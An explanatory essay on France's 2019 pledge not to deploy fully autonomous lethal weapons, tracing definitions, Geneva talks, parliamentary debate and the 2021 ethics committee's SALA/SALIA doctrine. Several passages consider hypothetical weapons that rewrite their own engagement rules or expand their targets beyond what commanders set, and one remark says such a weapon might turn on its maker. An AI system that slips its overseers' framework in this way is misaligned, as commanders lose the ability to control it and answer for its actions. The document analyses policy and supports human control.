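# Florence Parly's "Terminator will not parade on 14 July": France's 2019 pledge on autonomous weapons

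## Autonomous weapons and French policy before April 2019

On 5 April 2019 Florence Parly, the French Armed Forces Minister, promised that France would not deploy fully autonomous lethal weapons, saying "Terminator ne défilera pas au 14 juillet" ("Terminator will not parade on 14 July"). French forces parade down the Champs-Élysées before the president on that date, the national holiday. Terminator, the killing machine of James Cameron's 1984 film, was already a stock image in French writing on autonomous weapons. The legal scholar Julien Ancelin (2016) began his study *Les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes (SALA)* with the film. In *Terminator Ethics*, Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer (2014) complained of a "Terminator syndrome", the confusion of film robots with armed drones, which humans operate remotely.

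### What makes a weapon autonomous

In the broad sense, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, though states disagree about the limits of this definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers a weapon autonomous if it performs two "critical functions" alone, which are selecting a target (including searching for it and tracking it) and attacking it. Under this description, a drone that flies itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person decides when to shoot. *Pourquoi la France doit s'opposer au développement des robots tueurs* (2018) includes the Red Cross description. It is a report by Campagne contre les robots tueurs, the coalition of non-governmental organisations that has campaigned for a ban since 2013. French documents of these years call the whole class SALA, for *systèmes d'armes létales autonomes*.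 The armed forces ministry later gave the abbreviation a narrower meaning.

Automation is older and simpler than autonomy. A landmine explodes under enough weight, whether a soldier or a child steps on it. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has carried since 1980, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without waiting for its crew. Jeangène Vilmer compares it to a drinks machine because, although it is far more refined, a given signal still produces a given action. An autonomous system would decide for itself whether and when to fire, in changing surroundings that its designers could not map in advance, so its behaviour would be harder to predict. Vie publique's *Systèmes d'armes autonomes*, a French government explainer of November 2026, makes the same distinction but sets a higher bar for autonomy, quoting a parliamentary report according to which an autonomous system might even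 give itself a mission or depart from the original intention.

The distinction is not sharp. Jeangène Vilmer himself describes a continuum, and the campaigners classify the same Phalanx gun as a weapon with supervised autonomy. The choice of definition matters because a broad one includes weapons that navies have used for decades, while a narrow one may not cover any existing weapon.

Specialists also sort weapons by the place of the human in the "loop", the sequence that runs from finding a target to firing at it. With a human *in* the loop, the machine may find the target but a person decides whether to fire, as with an armed drone. With a human *on* the loop, the machine selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with missile defences. With the human *out of* the loop, the machine selects targets and fires without supervision. According to Jeangène Vilmer,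 unsupervised operation was accepted in 2014 only for non-lethal uses against equipment, such as electronic jamming. The dispute is over whether to allow it for killing. A weapon can switch between these modes, so the labels often describe how a crew is using it at a given moment.

Jeangène Vilmer considers "fully autonomous" a misuse of language, since people always design, program and deploy the weapon, and he doubts that any army wants one it cannot control. He also pointed out that governments could define the whole category as *fully* autonomous weapons, observe that these have little military use, and conclude that nobody will build them. The researcher Nicholas Marsh, whom he quotes, had warned campaigners that states might support a ban but set the threshold so high that it covered none of the robots those states wanted. Campaigners therefore shifted their focus from full autonomy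 to "meaningful human control". That standard has no agreed definition either, but its supporters say that an operator who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else about the target, would not meet it.

### The rules of war and the Geneva talks

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons as to any other. Under the rule of distinction, forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians who are not taking part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precaution requires commanders to do what is feasible to protect civilians, including calling off an attack when the target turns out not to be military. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also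 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to check whether it could use that weapon lawfully.

These rules are hard to turn into code. A soldier may not shoot an enemy who is out of the fight, but may sometimes shoot a civilian who is taking a direct part in it. Proportionality requires judging a target's value in a political and military situation that the machine has no information about. The campaigners conclude that no machine will be able to comply in the foreseeable future. Jeangène Vilmer accepts that the rules are hard to program but rejects that conclusion. He argues that because humans often break these rules, a machine should only have to do as well as a human in similar circumstances, and nobody can show that no machine ever will. He adds that commanders could confine such weapons to places with few civilians, such as under the sea, and to objects that are military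 by nature, such as tanks. The second argument is better because it does not depend on a machine that nobody has built. But it relies on humans deciding where the weapon may act and against what, which is already a good part of the control that campaigners ask for.

Jeangène Vilmer also thinks a ban would be redundant, because Article 36 reviews would keep any weapon that could not comply with the law out of service. The campaigners answer that very few states carry out these reviews, that each follows its own procedure, and that humanitarian law governs the use of weapons but not their development or production. This is a fair objection to relying on reviews worldwide, but it has less force against France, which does review its weapons.

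States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose members meet in Geneva. The treaty consists of a framework convention and five protocols, which ban or restrict particular weapons. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle, and campaigners have wanted a similar protocol for autonomous weapons.

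The CCW decides by consensus, so any state can block a finished treaty or the decision to begin negotiating one. The mandate for the 2018 talks, reproduced in Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018), required the expert group to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". In August 2018, by the campaigners' count, a majority of the 88 states present wanted to negotiate binding rules. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed any such step, so the group recommended only another ten days of meetings, with no text to negotiate.

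### France from 2013 to January 2019

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons. France replied on 30 May that it neither had nor planned to acquire robotic weapons able to open fire autonomously, because political leaders and commanders had to keep full responsibility for the use of force. In July the defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, gave an opposition senator the same answer. The 2019 promise was therefore not France's first, and the 2013 wording, as given in the campaigners' report, did not include the word "fully". The 2013 position was slightly at odds with France's own equipment. The same report cites the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, which counted France among the countries with defensive systems that can find a target and respond on their own once activated, including the SAMP/T missile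 battery.

French diplomats then helped to bring the subject into the CCW. Kane recalls that sixteen countries had spoken in favour of using that forum. French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel chaired the convention's 2013 annual meeting, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. On 11 November he proposed a mandate for a three-day informal meeting of experts, and on 15 November the states adopted it and extended the meeting to four days, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*. He also chaired that first meeting, in May 2014. It drew record attendance, and he called the discussions "very fruitful" in the press release from UN Geneva (2014).

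Over the next years France kept supporting talks but resisted the ban that campaigners wanted. In April 2016 it backed the creation of a formal expert group and said that a ban would be premature. The states set up the group that December, as the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records. The group did not meet until 13–17 November 2017 because some states had not paid their contributions. Brazil owed most of the money.

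France and Germany brought a joint proposal to that meeting for a legally non-binding political declaration, possibly followed by a code of conduct, and a body of technical experts within the CCW. *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017), a report on the debate for a disarmament group, records the French delegation's position. France described lethal autonomous weapons as entirely future systems and defined them as weapons with no human supervision once activated, which excludes any weapon with a human on the loop. It said that humans must keep the final decision on lethal force. It also said that it could not consider deploying such systems without proof that they could comply with humanitarian law, a weaker commitment than the unconditional statement of 2013.

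Belgium, Spain, Switzerland and the European Union supported the proposal, and Japan found it "persuasive and valuable". The United States opposed any declaration, binding or otherwise. Cuba and Algeria, which wanted a ban, also objected, and the Nobel Women's Initiative warned that a code of conduct might legitimise research towards autonomous weapons. Brazil also favoured a treaty but would accept a declaration if it helped to settle a definition. By the end of the week, 22 states had called for a ban.

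Germany sided with France even though its governing parties had promised in their 2018 coalition agreement to work for a worldwide ban on weapons beyond human control. *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, a commentary from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), attributes this partly to worry about limiting civilian AI research and partly to Berlin's wish for a common position with Paris, which would not support a full ban. Frank Sauer, an expert who attended the talks with a group opposed to the weapons, told ECFR that the declaration was a good first step, but that some countries might join it to prevent any further steps.

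The subject reached domestic politics in March 2018. On 20 March, in the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle. Stratégie dans le domaine de la défense*, the armed forces ministry told a deputy that AI would spread through all its operational systems, from target recognition to more autonomous robots, and that a roadmap would follow in April. The ministry gave one sentence of its answer to ethics and law, which it said "would also have to be examined". The same month, Parly announced investment of about €100 million a year.

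Days later the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani published his government-commissioned report on AI. The English version on AI for Humanity proposes a scale of autonomy for weapons like the one engineers use for cars, where a level 5 vehicle can handle anything a human driver could. The report would exclude missile defences, torpedoes and remotely operated systems from the category of lethal autonomous weapons. It says the public fears the equivalent of level 5, which many experts thought was a long way off. It treats humans' ultimate responsibility for lethal force as settled French policy, and says that military AI mostly assists human decision-makers. It also warns that anyone with a grounding in AI could make weapons from the components, since these now come from civilian companies. Villani suggested an observatory to watch for this, modelled on the one for nuclear, biological and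 chemical arms.

President Emmanuel Macron was blunter when *Wired* asked him at the end of the month whether machines could ever be trusted to decide to kill without human intervention. He said he was "dead against" it (Axios, 2018). Some automation would be technically possible, he said, but handing over that decision would abolish responsibility. The campaigners make much the same case, arguing that a machine cannot form criminal intent and a commander can hardly answer for what nobody could foresee. Jeangène Vilmer had called the problem complicated but soluble, since the state, the manufacturer, the programmer and the commander could all be held legally responsible. Macron's words did not change France's position in Geneva. In April, France and Germany repeated that humans must keep "sufficient control" over lethal weapons, a phrase close to the one Parly would adopt, and in August France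 was still proposing a declaration.

The campaigners attacked that gap in their November 2018 report, which has a chapter on France's "trouble jeu" (murky game). They suspected that the armed forces ministry and the arms industry were tempted to join the race, and cited French projects as evidence: the Neuron combat drone, meant to detect and recognise ground targets autonomously; the FURIOUS programme of infantry robots; and Man-Machine Teaming, a study of more autonomous systems for combat aircraft. These projects show that French weapons were gaining autonomy, but not that France was building what its president had refused. In two of the report's examples, the Optio armed ground robot and the Snibot robotic sniper, a human still gives the order to fire.

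The campaigners are more persuasive on diplomacy. They point out that opponents of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions also called those bans premature, and that states settle definitions while they negotiate a treaty, not before. France itself had first defended cluster munitions as indispensable and existing law as sufficient, then signed the 2008 convention banning them. In their report, the campaigners asked France to negotiate a binding preventive ban without delay, to specify what human control the critical functions require, and to adopt national policies and laws against developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons.

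Jean-Luc Lagleize, a centrist deputy, put those three demands to the foreign minister almost word for word in written question 14846. The official journal printed the question on 4 December 2018 and the answer on 29 January 2019, nine weeks before Parly's speech. In the Assemblée nationale's *Interdiction des systèmes d'armes létales autonomes (robots tueurs)*, the ministry replied that opening treaty negotiations immediately would not be "la réponse pertinente", the right response. This matched the position on timing of French diplomats in Geneva, who had used the word "premature". The ministry said that no international definition existed and that a ban would not be "opérant", or effective, because the powers able to build such weapons would in all likelihood not ratify it. It questioned the value of a preventive norm shared only by the states least concerned. France preferred to continue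 step by step in the CCW, where the August session had produced ten guiding principles, among them that humanitarian law applies to all weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use force.

The point about definitions is weak, for the reason the campaigners gave. The point about the major powers is serious, and the campaigners had only a partial answer. Their answer was that treaties stigmatise a weapon even among states that do not join, and the last American maker of cluster bombs had stopped production in 2016 although the United States never signed the ban. But the ministry's argument also counts against France's choice to keep the matter in a forum that needs American and Russian consent. If the two countries would not ratify a ban, they would not let one through that forum either. The ministry did not answer Lagleize's third demand, for a national policy against these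 weapons whatever other countries did.

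## What Parly said at Saclay and how it was received

Parly gave the speech on 5 April 2019 at Saclay, the research campus south of Paris. Her audience included generals, the head of arms procurement and members of the AI institute DATA IA. The prepared text, *Intelligence artificielle et défense* (Parly, 2019), is sixteen pages long, and little more than one page is about refusing killer robots. In most of the rest, she argued that French forces could not do without AI.

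### The case for military AI

Parly began with people who had lost to machines: Garry Kasparov at chess, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol at go, and Gene Lee, a former fighter pilot and US Air Force instructor whom an AI program beat in simulated air combat in 2016. She said that program could react 250 times faster than a human. She added that the armies of the main powers were already improving their algorithms and that France could not risk falling behind.

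Most of Parly's examples were undramatic. The navy was developing a platform to follow shipping worldwide in real time and pick out boats that suddenly left their usual course. Analysts would match thousands of satellite images with data from the dark web, and robots would clear mines and evacuate the wounded. She named six priorities for investment: decision-making and planning, intelligence, collaborative combat (aircraft, tanks, ships and drones that communicate and act together), robotics, cyberspace operations, and logistics and maintenance. None is called "weapons", but she added that AI would reach every armaments programme, from the Rafale fighter to Scorpion, the army's family of networked vehicles.

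Parly said that cyberattacks would become "high-frequency", like financial transactions, and that human action alone would be too slow to counter them. This argument is in tension with the refusal of autonomous weapons that made the speech famous. If speed justifies automatic defences against hackers, it may also justify them against missiles, as a deputy told the Assemblée nationale's defence committee the following year.

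The budget was €100 million a year from 2019 to 2025, or €700 million in all, for what Parly called the core of AI. She said the true figure would be much higher if it included all the systems that would contain some AI. Tran had already reported the annual sum in March 2018, in *France to increase investment in AI for future weapon systems*. The staffing target had grown from the 50 recruits Parly announced a year earlier to a network of 200 specialists by 2023, about half of them at the procurement agency's technical centre in Bruz, Brittany. A cell of about ten experts would coordinate the work.

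### The refusal of "killer robots"

Parly used the abbreviation SALA for the weapons she was refusing, but in a narrow sense. She described systems that could act without any form of human supervision, modify the framework of their mission, and even assign themselves new missions. She did not say whether a weapon had to meet all of these conditions or only one. For example, a drone that loses contact with its base and picks its own targets inside an area a commander has chosen is acting without supervision, but it has not changed its mission. It falls outside her category if every condition has to hold.

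She then stated "very categorically" that no such systems existed in theatres of operation. She said the debate was still legitimate because irresponsible states might one day develop them and non-state groups might get hold of them. Her statement was true on her own definition but already false on the Red Cross's broader one, which covers naval guns such as the Phalanx. Numerama's *Robots tueurs autonomes* (2026) reported that by November 2026 military autonomy existed at every stage of an engagement, from observation and identification to selecting and striking targets. This does not contradict Parly, because a weapon can do all of these things under some supervision and within a mission that people have set.

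Parly cited Macron, who had taken the same position in 2018, and said that France would not let a fully autonomous machine, beyond all human control, decide who lives and who dies. Her reasons were that such systems were fundamentally contrary to all French principles and of no operational interest to a state whose armed forces respect international law. "Nous n'en déploierons pas" (we will not deploy any), she said, and then delivered the line about Terminator.

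The objection of principle supports the promise better than the claim that the weapons are useless, because it would hold even if they turned out to be useful. If France promises to forgo weapons it considers useless, it gives up little, and a later government would have an excuse to drop the promise if that military assessment changed.

Parly set three principles for the AI that France would use: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and permanent responsibility of the command. She said AI would not move the "red lines" of humanitarian law, including proportionality and the distinction between combatants and non-combatants. However automated or autonomous a system is, she said, humans must define and approve its operating rules, rules of use and rules of engagement. They must also exercise sufficient control over it once it is deployed, but she did not say how much control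 is sufficient.

Parly announced two measures to uphold the principles. The first was a stronger version of France's existing legality review of new weapons, in which programme managers, military staffs and lawyers would work together. The second was a ministerial ethics committee made up of ministry staff and outsiders from science, philosophy, law and history. Parly said it would make France the first major military power with a permanent body on the ethics of new defence technologies. The committee would advise but had no power to stop a programme. She named its 18 members in December 2019 and, at its launch early the next year, spoke of "promesses tenues", or "promises kept" (Ministère des Armées, 2020).

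### What the wording leaves open

Parly promised not to deploy these weapons, but her promise did not cover researching, developing, producing or exporting them. Soon after the Terminator line, she called for more research on AI and for systems to be developed "de façon maîtrisée" (in a controlled way). France's statement of May 2013 had been broader, because it covered acquisition and was not limited to weapons that escape all supervision or rewrite their orders.

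The promise was also only a political commitment. Parly announced no bill to give it legal force, so a successor could abandon it without asking parliament. The €100 million a year had a firmer basis because the military programming law provided for it, as she told deputies a few days later.

Parly said that the questions raised by AI in military systems arise in all critical systems, including self-driving cars, and that an outright ban could not resolve them. This was a point about AI in general rather than a rejection of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Few people wanted to ban AI from cars or minesweeping, so her remark did not address the case for banning one kind of weapon. On 19 March, less than three weeks before the speech, her ministry had already rejected immediate negotiations on such a ban, in the same words that the foreign ministry had used in January. In the same answer, published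 by the Assemblée nationale, the ministry also complained that some people wanted to reduce all thinking about military AI to autonomous weapons.

That answer was to *Systèmes d'armes létales autonomes* (Toutut-Picard, 2018), in which a deputy had defined the weapons as systems that, once activated, can choose a target without *sufficient* human control. Parly's category covered only weapons with no human supervision *at all*. The deputy's definition therefore included weapons that a person supervises badly, while Parly's did not. An operator might have only a few seconds to veto a strike, for example, or watch too many drones at once. If France fielded such a weapon, it would break Parly's second principle but not the promise about Terminator. The principle is therefore the more demanding commitment, although hardly anyone quotes it.

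A narrow definition makes the promise easy to keep because it covers almost nothing that an army might want to buy. Fabien Gouttefarde and Claude de Ganay, the deputies who led a parliamentary inquiry into autonomous weapons, showed this when they presented their findings on 22 July 2020. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2020), they classed South Korea's SGR-A1 border gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as merely automated. Gouttefarde also described the Spice 250, an Israeli glide bomb with a range of 100 kilometres. In flight it compares what its sensors detect with an onboard library of about 300 targets, and if it loses its main target it can steer itself to a secondary one. The deputies' witnesses gave different answers when asked whether this counted as artificial intelligence. The bomb nevertheless falls outside Parly's definition, because people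 chose its library and mission and it neither changes its orders nor invents new ones.

### How the promise travelled

The first response in parliament was friendly. Loïc Kervran, a deputy of the governing party, submitted *Intelligence artificielle dans les armées*, a question to the government that the official journal printed on 11 April 2019. He asked whether a human brain would always be behind the decision to kill. Parly replied that humans must stay in command "en tout temps, en tout lieu et à tout moment" (at all times, in all places and at every moment) and keep sufficient control. Deputies from her party applauded. She did not mention Terminator, but her answer went further than that famous line because it was not limited to weapons that escape all supervision.

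Gouttefarde had arranged a round table for the same day, titled "Demain une guerre sans soldats ?" (Tomorrow, a war without soldiers?). The programme in the Assemblée nationale's *Les enjeux liés aux systèmes d'armes létales autonomes* (2019) included Marie-des-Neiges Ruffo de Calabre of the University of Namur, on the technical, legal and ethical constraints on military robots, and the legal scholar Julien Ancelin.

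Campaigners had been pressing Parly for a year. On 3 April 2018, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) wrote to her for clarification after she said that Man-Machine Teaming would keep "the human element" constantly in the decision loop. The Saclay promise fell well short of the demands that the Campagne contre les robots tueurs made in November 2018, because it was a policy rather than a law and covered use but not development or production.

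Officials at the ministry valued other parts of the speech. The group that prepared the ministry's AI strategy quoted Parly's sentence about choosing "la voie de la responsabilité" (the path of responsibility) while embracing AI's opportunities on the first page of its September 2019 report (Task Force IA, 2019). In a later interview on defence AI (Ministère des Armées, *Bertrand Rondepierre*), Rondepierre, referring to the investment drive, dated the French breakthrough to 2019, when Parly presented the country's priorities and ambitions.

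In December 2019 Parly published an article in Defense News, an American trade publication, as part of its outlook for 2020. Much of it repeated the Saclay speech in English, including the Gene Lee story and the definition of killer robots, but it put more emphasis on the refusal to deploy them. She kept the three principles and the ethics committee but left out the stronger legality review, the budget figures and the remark about a ban. At Saclay the Terminator line had come before the midpoint, followed by pages of investment plans. In the article it was the last sentence: "Terminator will never march down the Champs-Elysées on Bastille Day." The word "never" and the mention of the Champs-Elysées were new, but the promise still used the verb "deploy".

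Others then changed the line further, mostly without harm. The Russian state broadcaster RT left Bastille Day out of its headline, *'Terminator will never march down Champs-Elysees'*. In July 2020 Françoise Dumas, who chaired the defence committee, told its members that Terminator would not parade "sur les Champs-Élysées le 14 juillet", attributing the words to Parly in April 2019. *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* (de Ganay and Gouttefarde, 2020) also added the avenue to the line from the Saclay speech, but omitted 14 July.

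The researcher Laure de Rochegonde (2020), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS) in War and Laws of War*, translated Parly's line accurately but explained it as France's decision "not to develop" killer robots. She defined these using the Pentagon's 2012 formula, as weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Both changes broaden the commitment. If France had renounced the *development* of everything under that definition, it would have had to give up research that Parly was funding. The French business magazine L'Usine Nouvelle was more exact. According to the summary of its coverage in SDQuébec's *Mission d'information parlementaire sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes (SALA)* (2020), the magazine recalled that France would not deploy such systems and also reported the deputies' call for continued research.

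### Did France give anything up?

The obvious objection is that Parly had renounced something that did not exist. Gouttefarde, who supported the French position, came close to conceding this at the July 2020 hearing. He said that a weapon meeting the "pure and perfect" definition France proposes, one that grants itself its own rules, does not exist and is unlikely to, if only because it might turn on its maker. Some witnesses had asked him and de Ganay at the start of their inquiry why they were bothering with it.

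Several deputies raised the opposite objection. They expected autonomous weapons to arrive, and some thought they might be useful. According to the Assemblée nationale record, Thomas Gassilloud called their operational benefits "évidents" (obvious), notably because they could make up for small numbers of troops. Jacques Marilossian raised the drones that will accompany Europe's future combat aircraft. An enemy could jam their data link, and a fully autonomous drone would not need one. Olivier Becht pointed out that the Rafale already releases decoys automatically when a missile approaches, because a pilot would react too slowly. If technology also allowed the aircraft to fire back at the attacker automatically, he said, "on le fera !" (we will do it!). He thought this undesirable but unavoidable, since anyone who abstained would lose the fight.

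The two rapporteurs defended Parly's claim by arguing that an officer must be able to take back control of a machine at any moment, to cancel an order or give a new one, and bears responsibility for the decision to fire. They concluded that no army wants a weapon it cannot recall. De Ganay said that he and his colleague were more convinced by *semi*-autonomous weapons, particularly against swarms of drones and very fast missiles. Gouttefarde accepted that a human can no longer be in the loop against such missiles.

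This defends Parly's claim well, but it also shows how little the claim covers. Becht's aircraft would fire without a human decision, though it would not choose which war to fight. The pressure for speed that he described affects "sufficient human control", which France could relax considerably without breaking the promise about Terminator.

Bastien Lachaud, a left-wing deputy of La France insoumise who sat on the inquiry, made a related criticism in a note annexed to de Ganay and Gouttefarde's report. He wrote that a definition restricted to weapons with the human out of the loop should not lead people to neglect the grave misuses possible with the wider class. He wanted states to agree on precise cases as red lines, whereas Parly's red lines had been the general principles of humanitarian law, which already bound France. Lachaud also saw a contradiction in calling for limits on these weapons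 while promoting research into military AI, because other states might conclude that the negotiations were only for show.

One argument for the pledge is that a government can more easily renounce a weapon before its army owns any and its industry depends on the orders. Jean-Michel Jacques feared that autonomous weapons would one day be real, but he thanked the rapporteurs for raising the questions in advance, noting that the Nuremberg tribunal had set its rules after the events. De Ganay recalled a less encouraging precedent, the Church council that banned crossbows in 1139. The preventive ban on blinding lasers is a better precedent, but it was a treaty on a defined type of weapon, while Parly's pledge applied only to France and did not clearly define the weapons it covered.

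### The Terminator image

Dumas told the committee that killer robots aroused fears and fantasies in society, and that this had led the minister to make her declaration. According to IDEES's *Killer robots*, an Ipsos poll found that six in ten people across 26 countries strongly opposed the use of autonomous weapons, with similar results in France. It is less clear whether Parly's line calmed anyone, since Dumas explained only the motive for it, and people can oppose a weapon without picturing a film robot.

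Many people who worked on autonomous weapons thought the Terminator image did harm. Gouttefarde complained that Le Monde had illustrated his 2019 article on the subject with a red-eyed Terminator. De Ganay added that France Inter, the public radio station, had discussed their report on the morning of the hearing and had never used the term SALA, only "robots tueurs". Patrick Bezombes, an armaments engineer whom de Ganay and Gouttefarde quote, blamed scientists, industry and the media. He wrote that they had borrowed words such as "learning", "intelligence" and "autonomy" from living things, and were now like someone who tells a child Frankenstein stories and is surprised when the child has nightmares.

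Parly used the Terminator image to dismiss it, but she also gave it a minister's authority and made it the part of her speech that people remembered. The image suits her narrow definition because a humanoid that stops following orders is an extreme case, and a weapon that looks and behaves less dramatically seems harmless by comparison.

Campaigners disliked the image too, for nearly the opposite reason. *Les robots tueurs*, a leaflet from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes the belief that killer robots are drones or Terminator as a widespread misunderstanding. Manufacturers could build the ability to select and attack targets into a tank, a fighter jet or a warship. David Bertolotti, then director of strategic affairs at the French foreign ministry, made a similar point to de Ganay and Gouttefarde. He said public fears centred on Terminator-style autonomy, when armies could already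 fill battlefields with robots using simple programming.

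## How the pledge became French military doctrine

Parly had rejected fully autonomous weapons and set out three principles, but she had not given officers or engineers a test they could apply to a particular weapon. The ministry got one in April 2021, after two reports that were mainly about other subjects.

### Two reports with other priorities

The ministry's AI Task Force published the first report in September 2019. It headed the passage on ethics "Une réflexion éthique accaparée par les « robots-tueurs »" (ethical debate monopolised by "killer robots"). The Task Force was more interested in drones to escort crewed aircraft, software to sort satellite images, and robots for contaminated ground. It also reversed the campaigners' argument about humanitarian law, saying that if AI gave commanders a better picture of the battlefield, they would find it easier to tell combatants from civilians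 and to limit the damage.

The group acknowledged, though, that AI performed poorly in unfamiliar surroundings, sometimes made gross errors, and produced results that people could not always explain. Most users therefore still limited it to simple or less critical tasks. Battlefields are often unfamiliar, so these limitations were a practical reason not to let AI decide when to fire, but that reason would weaken as the technology improved.

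The second report came from de Ganay and Gouttefarde's 2020 parliamentary inquiry, which held some thirty hearings over nearly seven months. Some witnesses told the deputies that SALA already existed, others that they could never exist, and others that they might exist in the medium term. The deputies adopted the last view. They used Jeangène Vilmer's definition of SALA as weapons able to choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment.

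De Ganay and Gouttefarde also borrowed a scale of six levels from Thierry Berthier, a researcher at the Saint-Cyr military academy. At L0 a person operates the weapon remotely. At L3 the machine proposes a target and waits for permission to fire. At L4 it picks the target and fires by itself, but a supervisor can switch it off. At L5 the only way to stop it is to destroy it. The two deputies had no doubt that only L5 was a SALA.

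The deputies' scale does not match their definition. An L4 weapon chooses and engages targets alone, yet they did not count it as a SALA because someone can switch it off. The definition would have France renounce all weapons that kill without a human decision, but the scale would limit this to weapons that nobody can switch off. The deputies did not resolve this. Their main worry was that the argument over SALA would get in the way of research on military AI and France would fall behind, as it had on aerial drones.

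### What the ethics committee refused and what it allowed

When Parly inaugurated the Defence Ethics Committee on 10 January 2020, she asked it for an opinion on autonomous weapons. Its chair was Bernard Pêcheur of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and his deputy was General Henri Bentégeat, a former chief of the defence staff. The members included Jeangène Vilmer, who had argued against a ban in 2014, and several serving officers and ministry officials.

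The Comité d'éthique de la défense delivered its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* on 29 April 2021. The committee began with Jeangène Vilmer's old objection to the word "autonomous", which was that people write the whole program, including any part that lets the machine depart from its rules. It preferred the roboticists' term "decisional autonomy", meaning a machine's ability to make its own calculations and then carry out non-trivial actions in changing surroundings, within a specification. It then divided lethal weapons with this ability into two classes.

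The committee defines a SALA narrowly as a lethal system programmed to be able to change its own operating rules, particularly those for engaging targets, beyond the framework people have set for its use. This programming lets it calculate a decision to act without the command assessing the situation.

A SALIA, or *système d'armes létal intégrant de l'autonomie*, stays within its framework. Commanders may assign it tasks, including identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging targets, for a limited time, in a limited space and under conditions. They must first assess the situation, and they must take responsibility. The weapon must also have technical guarantees or built-in features that prevent failures and hijacking, and that stop commanders from giving up their functions of assessing the situation and reporting on it.

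The word "engaging" matters because a SALIA may fire without anyone approving the particular shot, provided that a commander has set its limits. Politicians have often described the doctrine as stricter than this. Pierre Pribetich, a Socialist deputy, sponsored a 2026 resolution calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (n° 2748)* (2026), he wrote that humans keep the final decision to engage with a SALIA. When deputies debated his text, Aurélien Saintoul of La France insoumise said that French doctrine guaranteed a "human in the loop" for every weapon. The 2021 definition requires neither a final human decision to engage nor a human in the loop. In an annex, the committee conceded that a weapon the Red Cross calls autonomous might count as only "semi-autonomous" under the French joint doctrine centre's terms. It added that the difference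 affected how to describe certain weapons already in service.

The Comité d'éthique de la défense gave four grounds for renouncing SALA:

- They would break the chain of command.
- They would violate the constitutional principle that the state must be free to dispose of its armed force.
- They would offer no assurance of respect for humanitarian law.
- They would be contrary to French military ethics, which the committee summed up as honour, dignity, control of force and humanity.

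The first two grounds follow almost directly from the definition, since a weapon that rewrites its own limits is no longer under its commanders' control. The third follows less directly. To illustrate it, the committee described a soldier facing an armed person with the build of an adult and the features of a child. Such a dilemma is new each time, and no programmer can settle it in advance. But the same dilemma would arise with a SALIA that identifies and engages people. The committee left it to commanders to keep a SALIA away from such situations, much as Jeangène Vilmer had proposed.

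The committee's conditions for SALIA therefore mostly concern people and procedures. It grouped them under five French words beginning with C. *Commandement* requires an unbroken chain of responsibility, and *contrôle des risques* requires risk analysis and lessons from each use. *Conformité* extends the legality review over the weapon's whole life, because an upgrade can invalidate an earlier approval. *Connaissance* means training political authorities as well as soldiers, and *confiance* means certifying the automated critical functions. None of the five sets a numerical limit, such as a maximum mission time or a minimum time for a human to react.

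The committee considered research on autonomy in lethal weapons legitimate and indispensable, so that France would not fall behind and could defend itself against other people's SALA. But it warned of "glissement progressif" (gradual slippage), by which engineers might arrive step by step at a weapon beyond human control, and it wanted ethical and legal checks on the research to prevent this. It went further than Parly had by saying that France should refuse to manufacture or export SALA as well as to use them.

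Parly responded in a speech at Creil air base on 10 May 2021. According to the text from the ministère des Armées, she said the opinion supported the position France had held for years, and that France "dit et dira toujours non aux robots-tueurs" (says and will always say no to killer robots). She did not address the refusal to manufacture or export, and she did not mention SALIA, although that was the class of weapon her ministry might buy. She called the committee a compass, and said that because an independent body was studying the ethics, the ministry could "libérer la recherche" (free up research) without crossing its red lines. But the minister appoints the committee's members and the committee can only advise, so it is a weak guarantee that the ministry will stay within those lines.

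### A drone looking for tanks

Suppose the army sends a drone to search a square ten kilometres across for two hours and destroy any tank it finds. A commander has studied the intelligence, concluded that only enemy armour is in the area, and set the boundary, the time, the type of target and the rules of engagement. The drone finds a tank, classifies it, fires and reports back. Although nobody has approved that particular strike, the drone is a SALIA if it has the required safeguards.

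Suppose the tanks then drive out of the square. The commander may move the boundary, but the committee insisted that the chain of command explicitly approve any new framework, however urgent the situation. If the drone's software can extend the boundary by itself, the drone is a SALA even if it never leaves the square, because the definition depends on what people have programmed the weapon to be able to do. It is also a SALA if it can add fuel lorries to its list of targets because it has "learned" that they accompany tanks. The drone may not send a second drone after the lorries unless commanders approve, because the committee ruled out one SALIA giving another a mission that exceeds the original framework without that approval.

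Learning that only improves the drone's recognition of tanks is harder to classify. The framework has not formally changed, since the order still specifies tanks, but the drone may now fire at vehicles it would have spared an hour earlier. The Comité d'éthique de la défense preferred engineers to do such training between missions, when they can check the data. It did not forbid learning in flight, but recommended that the ministry define the conditions for it.

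A drone remains a SALIA even when nobody can reach it to stop it. If the enemy jams the radio link, the joint doctrine centre's rules for semi-autonomous systems require the drone to keep strictly to its last orders, which may include returning to base or waiting for the link to come back. The committee suggested ways to preserve control, such as constant communication, tracking, recall, and self-destruction if the link fails. It wanted an emergency off switch only "si c'est opportun" (where appropriate).

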